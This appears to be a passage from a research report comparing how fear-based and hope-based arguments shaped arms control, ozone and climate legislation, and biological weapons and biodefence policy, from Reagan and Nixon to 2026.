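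But Reagan also wrote that day that he thought the Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that, without going soft on them, he ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He and Shultz discussed a small group of experts who would help open channels to Moscow. He also described a briefing on America's plans for nuclear war as "a most sobering experience".

Reagan wrote the entry late in a dangerous autumn. On 1 September Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In early November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders raised the readiness of some of their aircraft. Historians still disagree about how close this came to war. Reagan didn't mention the exercise in his diary, and most of the intelligence about the extent of Soviet alarm reached him in the following months. But the entry suggests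 that by mid-November he had begun to see Soviet fear as a danger in itself. He could act on this by reassuring Soviet leaders, whereas the film had only strengthened his wish for a deterrent. In January 1984 he gave a markedly more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, although he was also about to run for re-election.

#### The path to the 1987 treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Its history began well before the film:

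1. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Western Europe to answer Soviet ones, while offering to negotiate limits.
2. In November 1981, with large crowds protesting against the missiles in European cities, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have any. Some of his officials liked it because they expected Moscow to refuse.
3. Moscow did refuse. In November 1983, days after the film was broadcast, the first missiles arrived in West Germany and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.
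4. Gorbachev took power in March 1985. That November he and Reagan jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".
5. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they came close to agreeing to give up all their nuclear weapons, but the deal collapsed because Reagan would not confine research on the shield to the laboratory.
6. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that an agreement on intermediate-range missiles depend on limits to the shield, and the treaty followed within the year.

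The timing is strong evidence against the film being a main cause of the treaty. Reagan proposed the treaty's central term two years before he saw the film and announced the missile shield seven months before, and the treaty was signed four years after the broadcast. According to a popular story, he telegraphed the director, Nicholas Meyer, to credit the film with the treaty, but Meyer has since called this a myth. The protest movements are a more plausible cause. They made allied governments nervous enough to want a generous offer, and the zero option was partly a response to them.

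The case for the build-up is that NATO's missiles, which could hit Soviet territory within minutes, gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Without them, Gorbachev would have had little to gain by giving up his own. But their arrival in 1983 badly frightened the Soviet leadership and led it to walk out of the talks. Agreement came only under Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons and decided to drop the condition about the shield. His arrival was probably the largest single cause of the agreement.

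Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons also mattered, because some of his allies and former officials wanted him to back away when Gorbachev accepted the American offer. The film may have strengthened that dislike but didn't create it. Reagan had been saying since 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won.

### What still stands in 2026

| Commitment | In force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
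| International Atomic Energy Agency | from 1957 | Operating |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | from 1963 | Operating |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | from 1963 | In force, with no expiry date |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | from 1970 | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences | 1972–2002 | Ended when the United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Ended when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
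| New START | 2011–2026 | Expired |

The commitments that have lasted require little of the nuclear powers or offer most members some benefit. The ones that ended restricted weapons that two rivals might want, and either rival could leave or let the agreement lapse when relations worsened. Whether the message behind a commitment was fearful or hopeful predicts its survival less well. The test ban came out of a terrifying crisis and the IAEA out of a hopeful speech, and both are still in place. Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of the message from the effect of the terms, but terms that many governments could accept seem to have mattered more than the mood in which leaders adopted them.

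New START, which Barack Obama and the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It was failing well before it expired. The Republic reported that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, and in September 2025 Russia offered to keep observing the limits for another year. Donald Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but he apparently never replied.

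New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century (PBS News, 2026, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*). Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. He also wants China to join, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Trump's promise of a better treaty was a positive vision of a kind, and it made the limits already on offer easier to turn down. Russia said within a week that it would keep to the old limits if the United States did. By late September negotiations still had not begun, and the Kremlin complained that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The Federation of American Scientists points to funding cuts at the State Department and other agencies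 that would have to carry out a new agreement, so the United States may also be less able to negotiate than it was.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traces the line to Reagan and Gorbachev, 41 years earlier. The INF Treaty and New START have both ended since then. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

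## Fear and hope in ozone and climate policy

Nuclear treaties mainly bound a few rival governments, whereas rules to protect the ozone layer and the climate put costs on chemical companies, power stations and car buyers. Legislators had to vote on these rules while those affected watched, so the votes are a better guide than nuclear treaties to how ordinary legislators behave. The evidence comes almost entirely from Washington and Westminster. Nobody assigned the arguments at random, so their effects are hard to separate from those of cost, party and lobbying.

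| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | UK Climate Change Act, 2008 | US Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger described | Skin cancer | Global warming | Global warming and its economic damage | High prices, with warming in second place |
| Remedy on offer | Halve the use of certain gases | Rich countries cut emissions first | Legal limits on emissions, set years ahead | Tax credits for clean energy |
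| Benefit promised | Lives saved at small cost | Little that a senator could show voters | Certainty for investors | Jobs, factories and lower bills |
| Vote | Senate, 83–0 in favour | Senate, 95–0 against such terms | Commons, 463–3 in favour | Senate, 51–50 in favour |
| December 2026 | In force in every country | Never ratified by the US; its last targets ended in 2020 | In force, but the Conservatives pledge repeal | Partly repealed |

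### Skin cancer and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. They break down ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light, so losing it leads to more skin cancer. In May 1985 scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Treaty talks began in December 1986, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use in stages.

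Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that Reagan's Cabinet was divided until a few months before the signing. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted the full cut. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led a group that questioned the science and the cost. One White House aide complained that the administration might end up allied with Germany's Green Party.

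Both sides knew the cancer forecasts. What changed in May 1987 was that the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical of regulation, compared the deaths with the cost of preventing them. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, set out the case for a freeze followed by a 20% cut:

1. The measures would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075.
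2. Using a standard value for each life saved, and counting distant deaths for less than near ones, he valued this at $1,328 billion, or about $1.3 million per death.
3. The cost would be at most $13 billion.
4. The benefits were therefore about 100 times the costs.

A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. Moore thought this was also justified, though by a much smaller margin. He called his estimate a lower bound because it left out cataracts and non-fatal cancers. But it also assumed that nobody would respond to stronger sunlight by covering up, which pushes it upward. Even if the EPA had overstated the deaths tenfold, the benefits of the first step would still have been ten times the cost.

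This threat narrative included the cost of acting. Talking points by the Council of Economic Advisers (1987) for a meeting with Reagan on 18 June also put avoidable deaths and the duty to future generations before the small cost. Reagan wrote in his diary that day, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported.

Nobody knows what persuaded Reagan to support the ozone treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited Secretary of State Shultz, who lobbied behind the scenes. The National Security Archive thinks the economists must also have mattered, and notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened conservatives in the administration at the time. The Independent Institute, a think tank, reports that the sociologist Reiner Grundmann disputes that a cost-benefit analysis persuaded Reagan. DeCanio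 (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, gives economics a significant part but says officials also saw ethical questions as essential. Reagan had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987, but he left no record of saying that this influenced him. If it did, that would fit the finding that warnings work better when listeners feel personally at risk.

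The State Department also made an argument that did not depend on fear of cancer. It warned that without a treaty, American courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs at home, and American companies would bear costs that their foreign competitors did not. The treaty was therefore the cheaper option even for an official who doubted the science.

#### Fear or a cheap remedy

The European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted the second round of cuts, although their citizens faced the same danger from ozone loss. Industry explains much of the difference between their position and that of the United States. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, so its companies had already made the easiest change. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created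 demand for them.

The substitutes were therefore still only a forecast in 1987. Moore wrote that costs could fall well below his estimate if they turned out cheaper than expected. The treaty gave companies a reason to develop them, and its negotiators planned regular scientific reviews so that governments could tighten the limits later. Fear of cancer brought the ozone layer to Reagan's attention and probably kept Congress interested. The low estimated cost did more than fear to determine how far he would go, because his advisers had been arguing over the cost, not the harm of cancer.

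The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988, and it came into force in January 1989. By then scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and in 1990 governments agreed to stop making CFCs altogether. The ozone layer is on track to recover within decades, and the EPA estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons don't harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

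### Kyoto: 95 votes to none

Supporters of a climate treaty hoped to repeat this success, but Lieberman rejected the comparison in *Doomsday Déjà vu*. In July 1997, less than five months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the country should not sign a climate treaty unless developing countries accepted emissions limits in the same period as rich ones and the treaty would not seriously harm the American economy. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, sponsored the resolution.

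The resolution did not deny that the climate was changing, and five years earlier the Senate had approved the UN climate convention, which aimed to prevent dangerous warming. Byrd took the danger seriously and Hagel doubted the science, but both could vote for the text because it concerned only the remedy. The 95 votes therefore don't show how many senators were worried, only that even worried senators would not accept these terms.

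Kyoto asked the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012, which meant burning less coal and oil throughout the economy. No company could offer a replacement for those fuels as DuPont could for CFCs. Coal companies, carmakers and trade unions all objected. Even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who praised Reagan's use of cost-benefit analysis on ozone, had written that Kyoto failed partly because its costs were huge and its benefits small, as the Independent Institute points out. Moore, the economist who valued the ozone treaty at 100 times its cost, also later wrote a book arguing that people should not worry about global warming.

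The Montreal Protocol also gave poorer countries extra time, so exemptions alone do not explain why the United States refused to ratify Kyoto. But Montreal eventually bound every country, and it restricted trade with those that stayed out. Kyoto set no limits for China or India and did not penalize them for declining. An American senator could see who would lose under Kyoto but could not promise much benefit to the climate.

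The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. More vivid warnings might have changed some votes on the Senate's 1997 Byrd-Hagel Resolution, but they would not have addressed its objections, which were about fairness and cost.

### The Big Ask and the UK Climate Change Act

British campaigners avoided Kyoto's problem by asking for a target without specifying how to meet it. The idea came from a conversation at Friends of the Earth in late 2004. Bryony Worthington, a climate campaigner there, had noticed that British emissions had stopped falling even though ministers kept publishing strategies. She wanted legally binding carbon budgets, which cap total emissions over several years, so that a government could not miss its targets for a decade and then blame its predecessors. Her colleague Martyn Williams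 wrote a two-page draft bill.

Carter and Childs, in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, describe how the campaign, called the Big Ask, then worked on members of parliament. Childs was on the campaign team, so the account may be generous, but it is unusually specific about what moved legislators:

- **Constituents.** Supporters sent postcards asking their MP to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition. About 200 postcards seemed to be enough to win a signature, so local groups spread their effort across constituencies. In the end 412 MPs signed, or 64% of the Commons.
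- **Business.** In July 2005 energy companies joined environmental groups in asking the prime minister for annual targets, which would give them the certainty to invest.
- **Party rivalry.** David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, wanted to shed his party's "nasty" image and backed the bill on 1 September 2006. David Miliband, the Labour environment secretary, said in private that Labour could not be seen as the only party against it. Within six weeks he promised legislation.

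The campaign used rock concerts and celebrities to make support feel "aspirational", in Carter and Childs's word. Warnings also played a part. In mid-September 2006, a report by the Tyndall Centre, a climate research body, said the government had four years to start cutting emissions seriously. It led the BBC's evening news. The Stern Review, a study for the Treasury, estimated that unchecked warming would cost 5% to 20% of the world's output and that preventing it would cost about 1%. But Stern published it on 30 October, more than two weeks after Miliband's promise, so it could have influenced his decision only through drafts or advance briefings.

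Party rivalry best explains the timing, because ministers had been hearing about the danger for years. A hostile business campaign against an energy tax in 1999 and protests over fuel prices in 2000 had made them cautious, and they acted when opposing action became more embarrassing than supporting it.

Events abroad support this reading. Friends of the Earth groups in seven European countries ran versions of the same campaign from 2008, some with help from the British Foreign Office. They found it hard to pressure individual legislators where voters choose between party lists, and the financial crisis pushed climate change down the agenda. In Hungary more than 400 civil society groups backed a draft bill, but the government withdrew it just before the 2010 election. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden later passed climate laws, though Carter and Childs don't say how much the campaigns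 contributed.

On 28 October 2008 the Commons passed the British bill by 463 votes to 3, with 131 Conservatives in favour. Campaigners had won a target of an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 instead of 60%, but not the annual targets they wanted. The Act created an independent Climate Change Committee, which recommends carbon budgets and reports on progress but makes no decisions itself. Cameron had wanted it to set targets, but the Labour government refused.

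#### Why the consensus broke

The Act has done very well on the ladder of outcomes. Theresa May's Conservative government tightened the 2050 target to net zero in 2019. The High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that ministers' plans for meeting a carbon budget were unlawful, so the courts have enforced the law against the party in power. According to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025), 69 countries now have similar laws, up from four in 2008.

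In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) blames the Act for higher energy bills and the loss of industry, but says the party is not giving up on climate change, so the dispute is about the remedy. Carbon Brief replies that the Act doesn't tell ministers which policies to adopt, that expensive gas was the main cause of high bills, and that the Climate Change Committee puts the net cost of reaching net zero at about 0.2% of national output. Theresa May called the pledge a "retrograde step".

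The Act's design probably delayed this fight. Friends of the Earth had deliberately left out how Britain should meet its targets, and even avoided opposing nuclear power, so in 2008 hardly any MP could point to a constituent who would lose. The costs became visible later, through rules on heating and cars and levies on bills. Meanwhile, the incentives of party competition reversed. In 2006 Cameron gained by competing with Labour for green voters. By 2025 Reform UK, a party to the Conservatives' right that had promised to "ditch net-zero", was leading the polls.

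Supporters of the Act now argue mainly from its material benefits. The UK government's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action* begins its case for the 2038–2042 carbon budget with protection from fossil fuel price shocks, such as those that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Iran war, before turning to health, nature and "climate disaster for future generations". Green Alliance's *Carbon Budget 7 Debate* (2026), a campaigners' briefing, says that carbon budgets are about improving people's lives as well as cutting emissions. These arguments did not win back the Conservatives. On 24 June 2026 the Commons approved the budget by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). All 85 Conservatives who voted opposed it, while all the Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, and Scottish and Welsh nationalist MPs who voted supported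 it. In September Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, put down a motion for a bill to repeal the Act.

The law still stands because its supporters have a majority. It has not yet faced a government that wants to abolish it.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

Democrats in the United States argued from economic benefits from the start. Their Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 contained the largest climate programme in the country's history, then estimated at about $370 billion. Its name referred to prices, and its sponsors talked mostly about jobs, factories and cheaper energy, though President Biden also called it a historic step on climate.

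The most important vote was Joe Manchin's. Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, rejected a larger bill in December 2021, partly because he feared it would raise inflation. He accepted the smaller one after his party promised to reduce the deficit and to keep leasing federal land and water for oil and gas. Framing the bill around material benefits may have helped him defend his vote at home, but he had also won substantial changes to the text. No Republican in either chamber voted for the bill.

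Supporters expected the law's benefits to protect it later, which was reasonable given Patashnik's point that reforms need defenders. By several counts, companies put about four-fifths of the new factory investment in districts represented by Republicans. At first, the benefits seemed to protect the law. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the energy credits, and 21 signed a similar letter in March 2025.

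Nearly all of them then voted for the budget law that cut back the credits. It passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 on 1 July 2025 (Holland & Knight, *Senate Passes Bill to Scale Back Clean Energy Tax Credits*, 2025) and the House by 218 to 214 two days later. Donald Trump had campaigned on ending what he called the "Green New Scam", and Republicans needed savings to help pay for extending his 2017 tax cuts. A member who voted no to save a battery factory would also have been voting against the president's domestic programme.

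#### Which parts survived

The figures below are in billions of dollars for 2026 to 2033 and come from the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). The first column shows the 2023 estimate of what the government would have saved by repealing each part of the 2022 law. The second shows what the government expected to save from the 2025 changes.

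| Tax credit | Full repeal | 2025 law | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older credits for renewable power (production and investment) | 105.9 | 0 | Kept for plants begun before 2025 |
| New credit for producing clean electricity | 25.2 | 15.5 | Early deadlines for wind and solar |
| New credit for investing in clean electricity | 90.5 | 136.7 | Early deadlines for wind and solar |
| Existing nuclear plants | 24.9 | 0 | Kept |
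| Carbon capture | 27.6 | −10.9 | Kept and made more generous |
| Making clean energy parts | 100.8 | 48.8 | Cut by about half |

The two columns are only a rough guide because the estimates were made two years apart with different methods, which is why the 2025 law appears to save more on one credit than abolishing it would have. To qualify for credits, wind and solar farms now have to start construction before 5 July 2026 or produce power before 2028, while nuclear and other carbon-free plants have until 2033 to start. Credits for buying electric cars ended on 30 September 2025, according to the National Law Review. In the Senate, Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, tried to save credits for energy-efficient homes but lost by 49 votes to 51, according to her office's *Summary of Select Clean Energy Provisions*.

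Location explains little of this pattern. Texas and Iowa, both Republican states, are among the largest producers of wind power, and wind lost its long-term support anyway. Three other things fit better:

- **Money already committed was safe.** Plants begun before 2025 keep their credits for years. The government had also awarded all of a separate $10 billion fund for factories and industrial projects by January 2025, and Congress did not take it back.
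- **Technologies that Republicans liked did well.** Nuclear, geothermal and carbon capture had friends among utilities and oil companies. The House draft would have ended the nuclear credits early, but Morgan Lewis' *The Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on Nuclear Tax Incentives* (2025) notes that the final law spared them. Congress even extended the factory credit to coal used in steelmaking.
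- **A few senators had leverage.** Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, whose vote the leadership needed, was among the Republicans who won wind and solar developers a year to start building. The House had offered 60 days.

Households defended the 2022 law less effectively than companies did. Millions of them had claimed its credits for insulation, heat pumps or cars, but each gained only once and had no lobbyist. Many probably never connected the money with the law, since about seven in ten Americans said in a 2023 poll that they knew little or nothing about it. Because most voters didn't hear the sponsors' message, the law is a weak test of that message. It is a better test of the idea that material benefits protect a policy. The benefits protected some of the law, mainly where the recipients were organised and had allies in the governing party.

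Promoting a policy for the jobs it would create also gave opponents a way to measure it. The American Energy Alliance, a lobbying group, claimed in *Repeal the IRA in the Reconciliation Bill* (2025) that each job had cost taxpayers $2 million to $7 million and that over 40% of the announced projects had been delayed or cancelled. Many factories had not yet opened, so supporters had few workers to point to in reply. British Conservatives similarly judged the Climate Change Act by household bills.

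#### The same Senate, seven weeks later

The Kigali Amendment comes closest to a comparison with the message held constant. On 21 September 2022, the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans voting for it. Less than seven weeks earlier, the same Senate had passed the Inflation Reduction Act without a single Republican vote. The amendment's supporters also talked about American jobs, and industry groups forecast 33,000 new manufacturing jobs.

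The policies differed in most other respects. Chemical companies and makers of air conditioners wanted the amendment because they already sold replacements for HFCs and hoped to export them. The amendment needed no new taxes or subsidies. In December 2020, Trump had signed the domestic law that phases down HFCs, so Republicans could support the amendment without siding against him. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so its supporters had to look for terms that both parties could accept. By contrast, Democrats had used a budget procedure that let them pass the Inflation Reduction Act alone.

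Before approving the amendment, senators also addressed the complaint that had sunk the Kyoto Protocol by voting 96 to 0 for a statement that China should no longer count as a developing country under the treaty. Three years later, the budget law that dismantled much of the Inflation Reduction Act left the HFC phase-down in place.

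## Fear and hope in policy on biological weapons and pandemics

American presidents have made decisions about biological weapons both calmly and in alarm, which allows a comparison that is rarely possible in nuclear history. In 1969 Richard Nixon gave up the country's biological weapons after an internal review. George W. Bush and Congress spent billions of dollars on defence against such weapons in response to the anthrax letters of 2001. Most of the evidence concerns a few American leaders. Knowledge of Soviet thinking depends heavily on interviews with former scientists, because Russia keeps the official archives closed.

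### Nixon's renunciation

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects declassified papers that contain little alarm about epidemics or an arms race. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, recommended a review that April because he expected growing criticism of the weapons programmes while the Vietnam War was already unpopular. The review began in late May. The biologist Matthew Meselson sent his former Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little military use. The president's science advisers recommended destroying the weapons.

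Nixon gave up little that his officials wanted when he renounced biological weapons. The Defense and State Departments both favoured keeping research for defence and to guard against technological surprise, and the United States still had its nuclear weapons. The speechwriter William Safire recalled that when he asked what would happen if an enemy used germs first, Nixon said he would "nuke 'em".

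Nixon also wanted credit as a peacemaker. The day after the announcement, Kissinger told White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this. In public, Nixon appealed to the interests of humanity, warning that mankind already held too many of the seeds of its own destruction, but the private papers are mostly about usefulness and publicity.

In the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Nixon ordered officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer separately to a chemical warfare programme and a biological research programme. Laird later explained that separate names could bring "potential humanitarian dividends". They also let Nixon renounce biological weapons while keeping most chemical weapons.

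Every government since has upheld the decision, although a Senate inquiry revealed in 1975 that the CIA had secretly kept a small stock, including 100 grams of anthrax. A calm decision can therefore last more than half a century, at least when it requires giving up little.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had already proposed a treaty banning only biological weapons, which earlier negotiators had always discussed together with chemical ones. Nixon (1969) supported the treaty's aims and said he would seek the "necessary safeguards". But according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site inspection and a ban on research from the British draft. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

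Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons may have weakened the case for inspecting other countries' programs. Officials who thought the weapons had little military value had less reason to fight Moscow over access to its laboratories, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a country that cheated.

At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, including seven or eight plants that together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

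American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991 to close the Soviet biological weapons programme, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed and promised to abolish it. Talks about access to Russian military laboratories ended in 1996, and three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

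Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, adds that renunciation and the treaty reassured Western governments too much, so they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and lost people who understood the weapons. Even after Sverdlovsk, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". Davis was writing for a biodefence audience that wanted more attention, but the poor quality of Western intelligence on the Soviet programme supports his argument.

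### What Moscow believed

American agencies gave Soviet leaders another reason to distrust Nixon. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

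Historians disagree about how much damage the deception did. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), the former diplomat and intelligence analyst Garthoff asked whether the Americans had been "a little too clever". In a 2012 book, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded from his interviews that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

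The false messages reached Moscow while Soviet officials were considering the expansion, and neither the dates nor the documents rule out that the messages influenced the decision. But a 1967 Soviet decree had already called for preparations to match what Moscow saw as an extensive American programme, and the Soviet effort had begun in 1928, when no other country had one. The deception probably confirmed an existing suspicion. The CIA's hidden stock can't have caused the expansion, because it became public four years later.

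Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, gives more weight to ambition and fear inside the Soviet system. In the late 1960s the programme was so unproductive that, according to one of its scientists, the military considered ending it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up with Western molecular biology. He probably argued that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to create new weapons, and he won over the general in charge of biological warfare. Colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal. If the account is right, Ovchinnikov used a threat narrative about a rival to get funding for biology, and Soviet leaders paid for the largest biological weapons programme in history.

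Nixon's public gestures had little effect on this belief. American officials let reporters watch the destruction of the stocks and in August 1972 showed the Soviet health minister round a former weapons site, but he complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to as well. Nixon had also allowed research into offensive uses where defence required it. This could look like a weapons programme to outsiders, and nobody could show otherwise without inspections.

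### A novel, an exercise and five deaths

American officials paid little attention to the threat of germ attacks on civilians in the early 1990s, even though Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 that an aircraft spreading 100 kilograms of anthrax on a clear, calm night could kill one to three million people. In 1998, after reading a thriller, President Bill Clinton acted on the threat.

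Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event* (1997) describes a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York. According to TIME, Clinton read the book, met scientists and Cabinet members in April 1998 to discuss bioterrorism, and then sent the experts to brief his officials. That October he signed a budget with about $51 million for a civilian stockpile of drugs and vaccines. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the government's spending plans an exaggerated response to a work of fiction.

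Clinton said that real attacks had also influenced him, including the Oklahoma City bombing and the release of sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, both in 1995. The novel probably affected the timing of his policy more than its direction. It gave him a story in which particular people died, and his advisers already had a remedy he could order.

In June 2001 researchers at Johns Hopkins University and several partner institutes ran an exercise called Dark Winter for former senior officials. Sam Nunn, a retired senator, played the president. In the scenario, terrorists released smallpox in three states, and the government had about 12 million doses of vaccine. After two simulated weeks the players faced 16,000 cases in 25 states, and the organisers projected that in the worst case a million people could die. The organisers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, but later estimates from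 historical outbreaks were closer to three to six. The scenario was therefore more frightening than past outbreaks justified, though the shortage of vaccine was real.

Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly saw a briefing on Dark Winter on 20 September 2001, nine days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The first of several letters containing anthrax had been mailed to news organisations two days earlier, and later ones went to two senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill.

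Congress then passed three laws with almost no opposition:

| Law | Final votes | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, 2002 | Senate 98–0, House 425–1 | Money for the stockpile, health departments and hospitals; tighter control of dangerous germs |
| Project BioShield Act, 2004 | Senate 99–0, House 414–2 | $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines that have no ordinary market |
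| Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, 2006 | No recorded vote | One official in charge of health emergencies, and an agency to develop countermeasures |

Fear was most useful in biodefense policy. Legislators had felt the danger personally when an anthrax letter closed a Senate office building, and they could respond by voting for drug purchases and grants. In Witte's terms, both threat and efficacy were high. It also helped that hardly anyone stood to lose from these measures, which would be less true of a rule on AI companies.

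The fear was less persuasive when individuals had to act on it. The government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American, but when Bush asked up to half a million health workers to be vaccinated in 2003, fewer than 40,000 agreed. Many worried about the vaccine's side effects at a time when nobody had smallpox.

### Panic and neglect in the budget

Public health experts complain of a cycle of panic and neglect, in which funding surges after an outbreak or attack and falls once the danger leaves the news. Kadlec (2014), in *Testimony of Robert P. Kadlec M.D.*, told a House subcommittee that bioterrorism had not received the attention it deserved. People who work on a threat usually say it deserves more attention, so budgets are better evidence of neglect.

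Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in the 2001 budget year to about $4 billion in 2002. Biodefence research funding at the National Institutes of Health grew from about $50 million to more than $1.5 billion within a few years. The approximate figures below show what happened to three parts of the effort before Covid-19.

| Programme | Before the letters | Early 2000s | 2020 budget |
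|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to state and local health departments | Tens of millions | $940 million a year | $675 million |
| Grants to prepare hospitals | None | $515 million a year | $275 million |
| BioShield purchases | None | $560 million a year on average | $735 million |

After inflation, the grants to health departments had lost about half their value and the hospital grants about 60%, while BioShield's funding had roughly kept its value. The neglect was therefore uneven, and even the hospital grants stayed above their level before 2001. BioShield buys products from companies, which have lobbyists and a direct interest in the next contract. Health departments spend their grants mostly on staff and training, and few voters notice when those decline. Similarly, organised recipients of the clean energy credits kept more of their support than households did.

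Emergency money follows the news more closely. Congress provided about $6 billion against pandemic flu in 2005 and 2006, after Bush read a history of the 1918 epidemic. It then provided $7.7 billion for swine flu in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014. During the Zika outbreak of 2016, Congress took more than seven months to approve $1.1 billion, and officials moved money from other health programmes while they waited.

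Fear of an anthrax attack shaped what the stockpile bought. For much of the 2010s, anthrax vaccine took up nearly half of its annual budget. Officials had handed out most of its N95 masks in 2009 and never fully replaced them, so they began 2020 with about 12 million, too few to protect the country against a respiratory virus.

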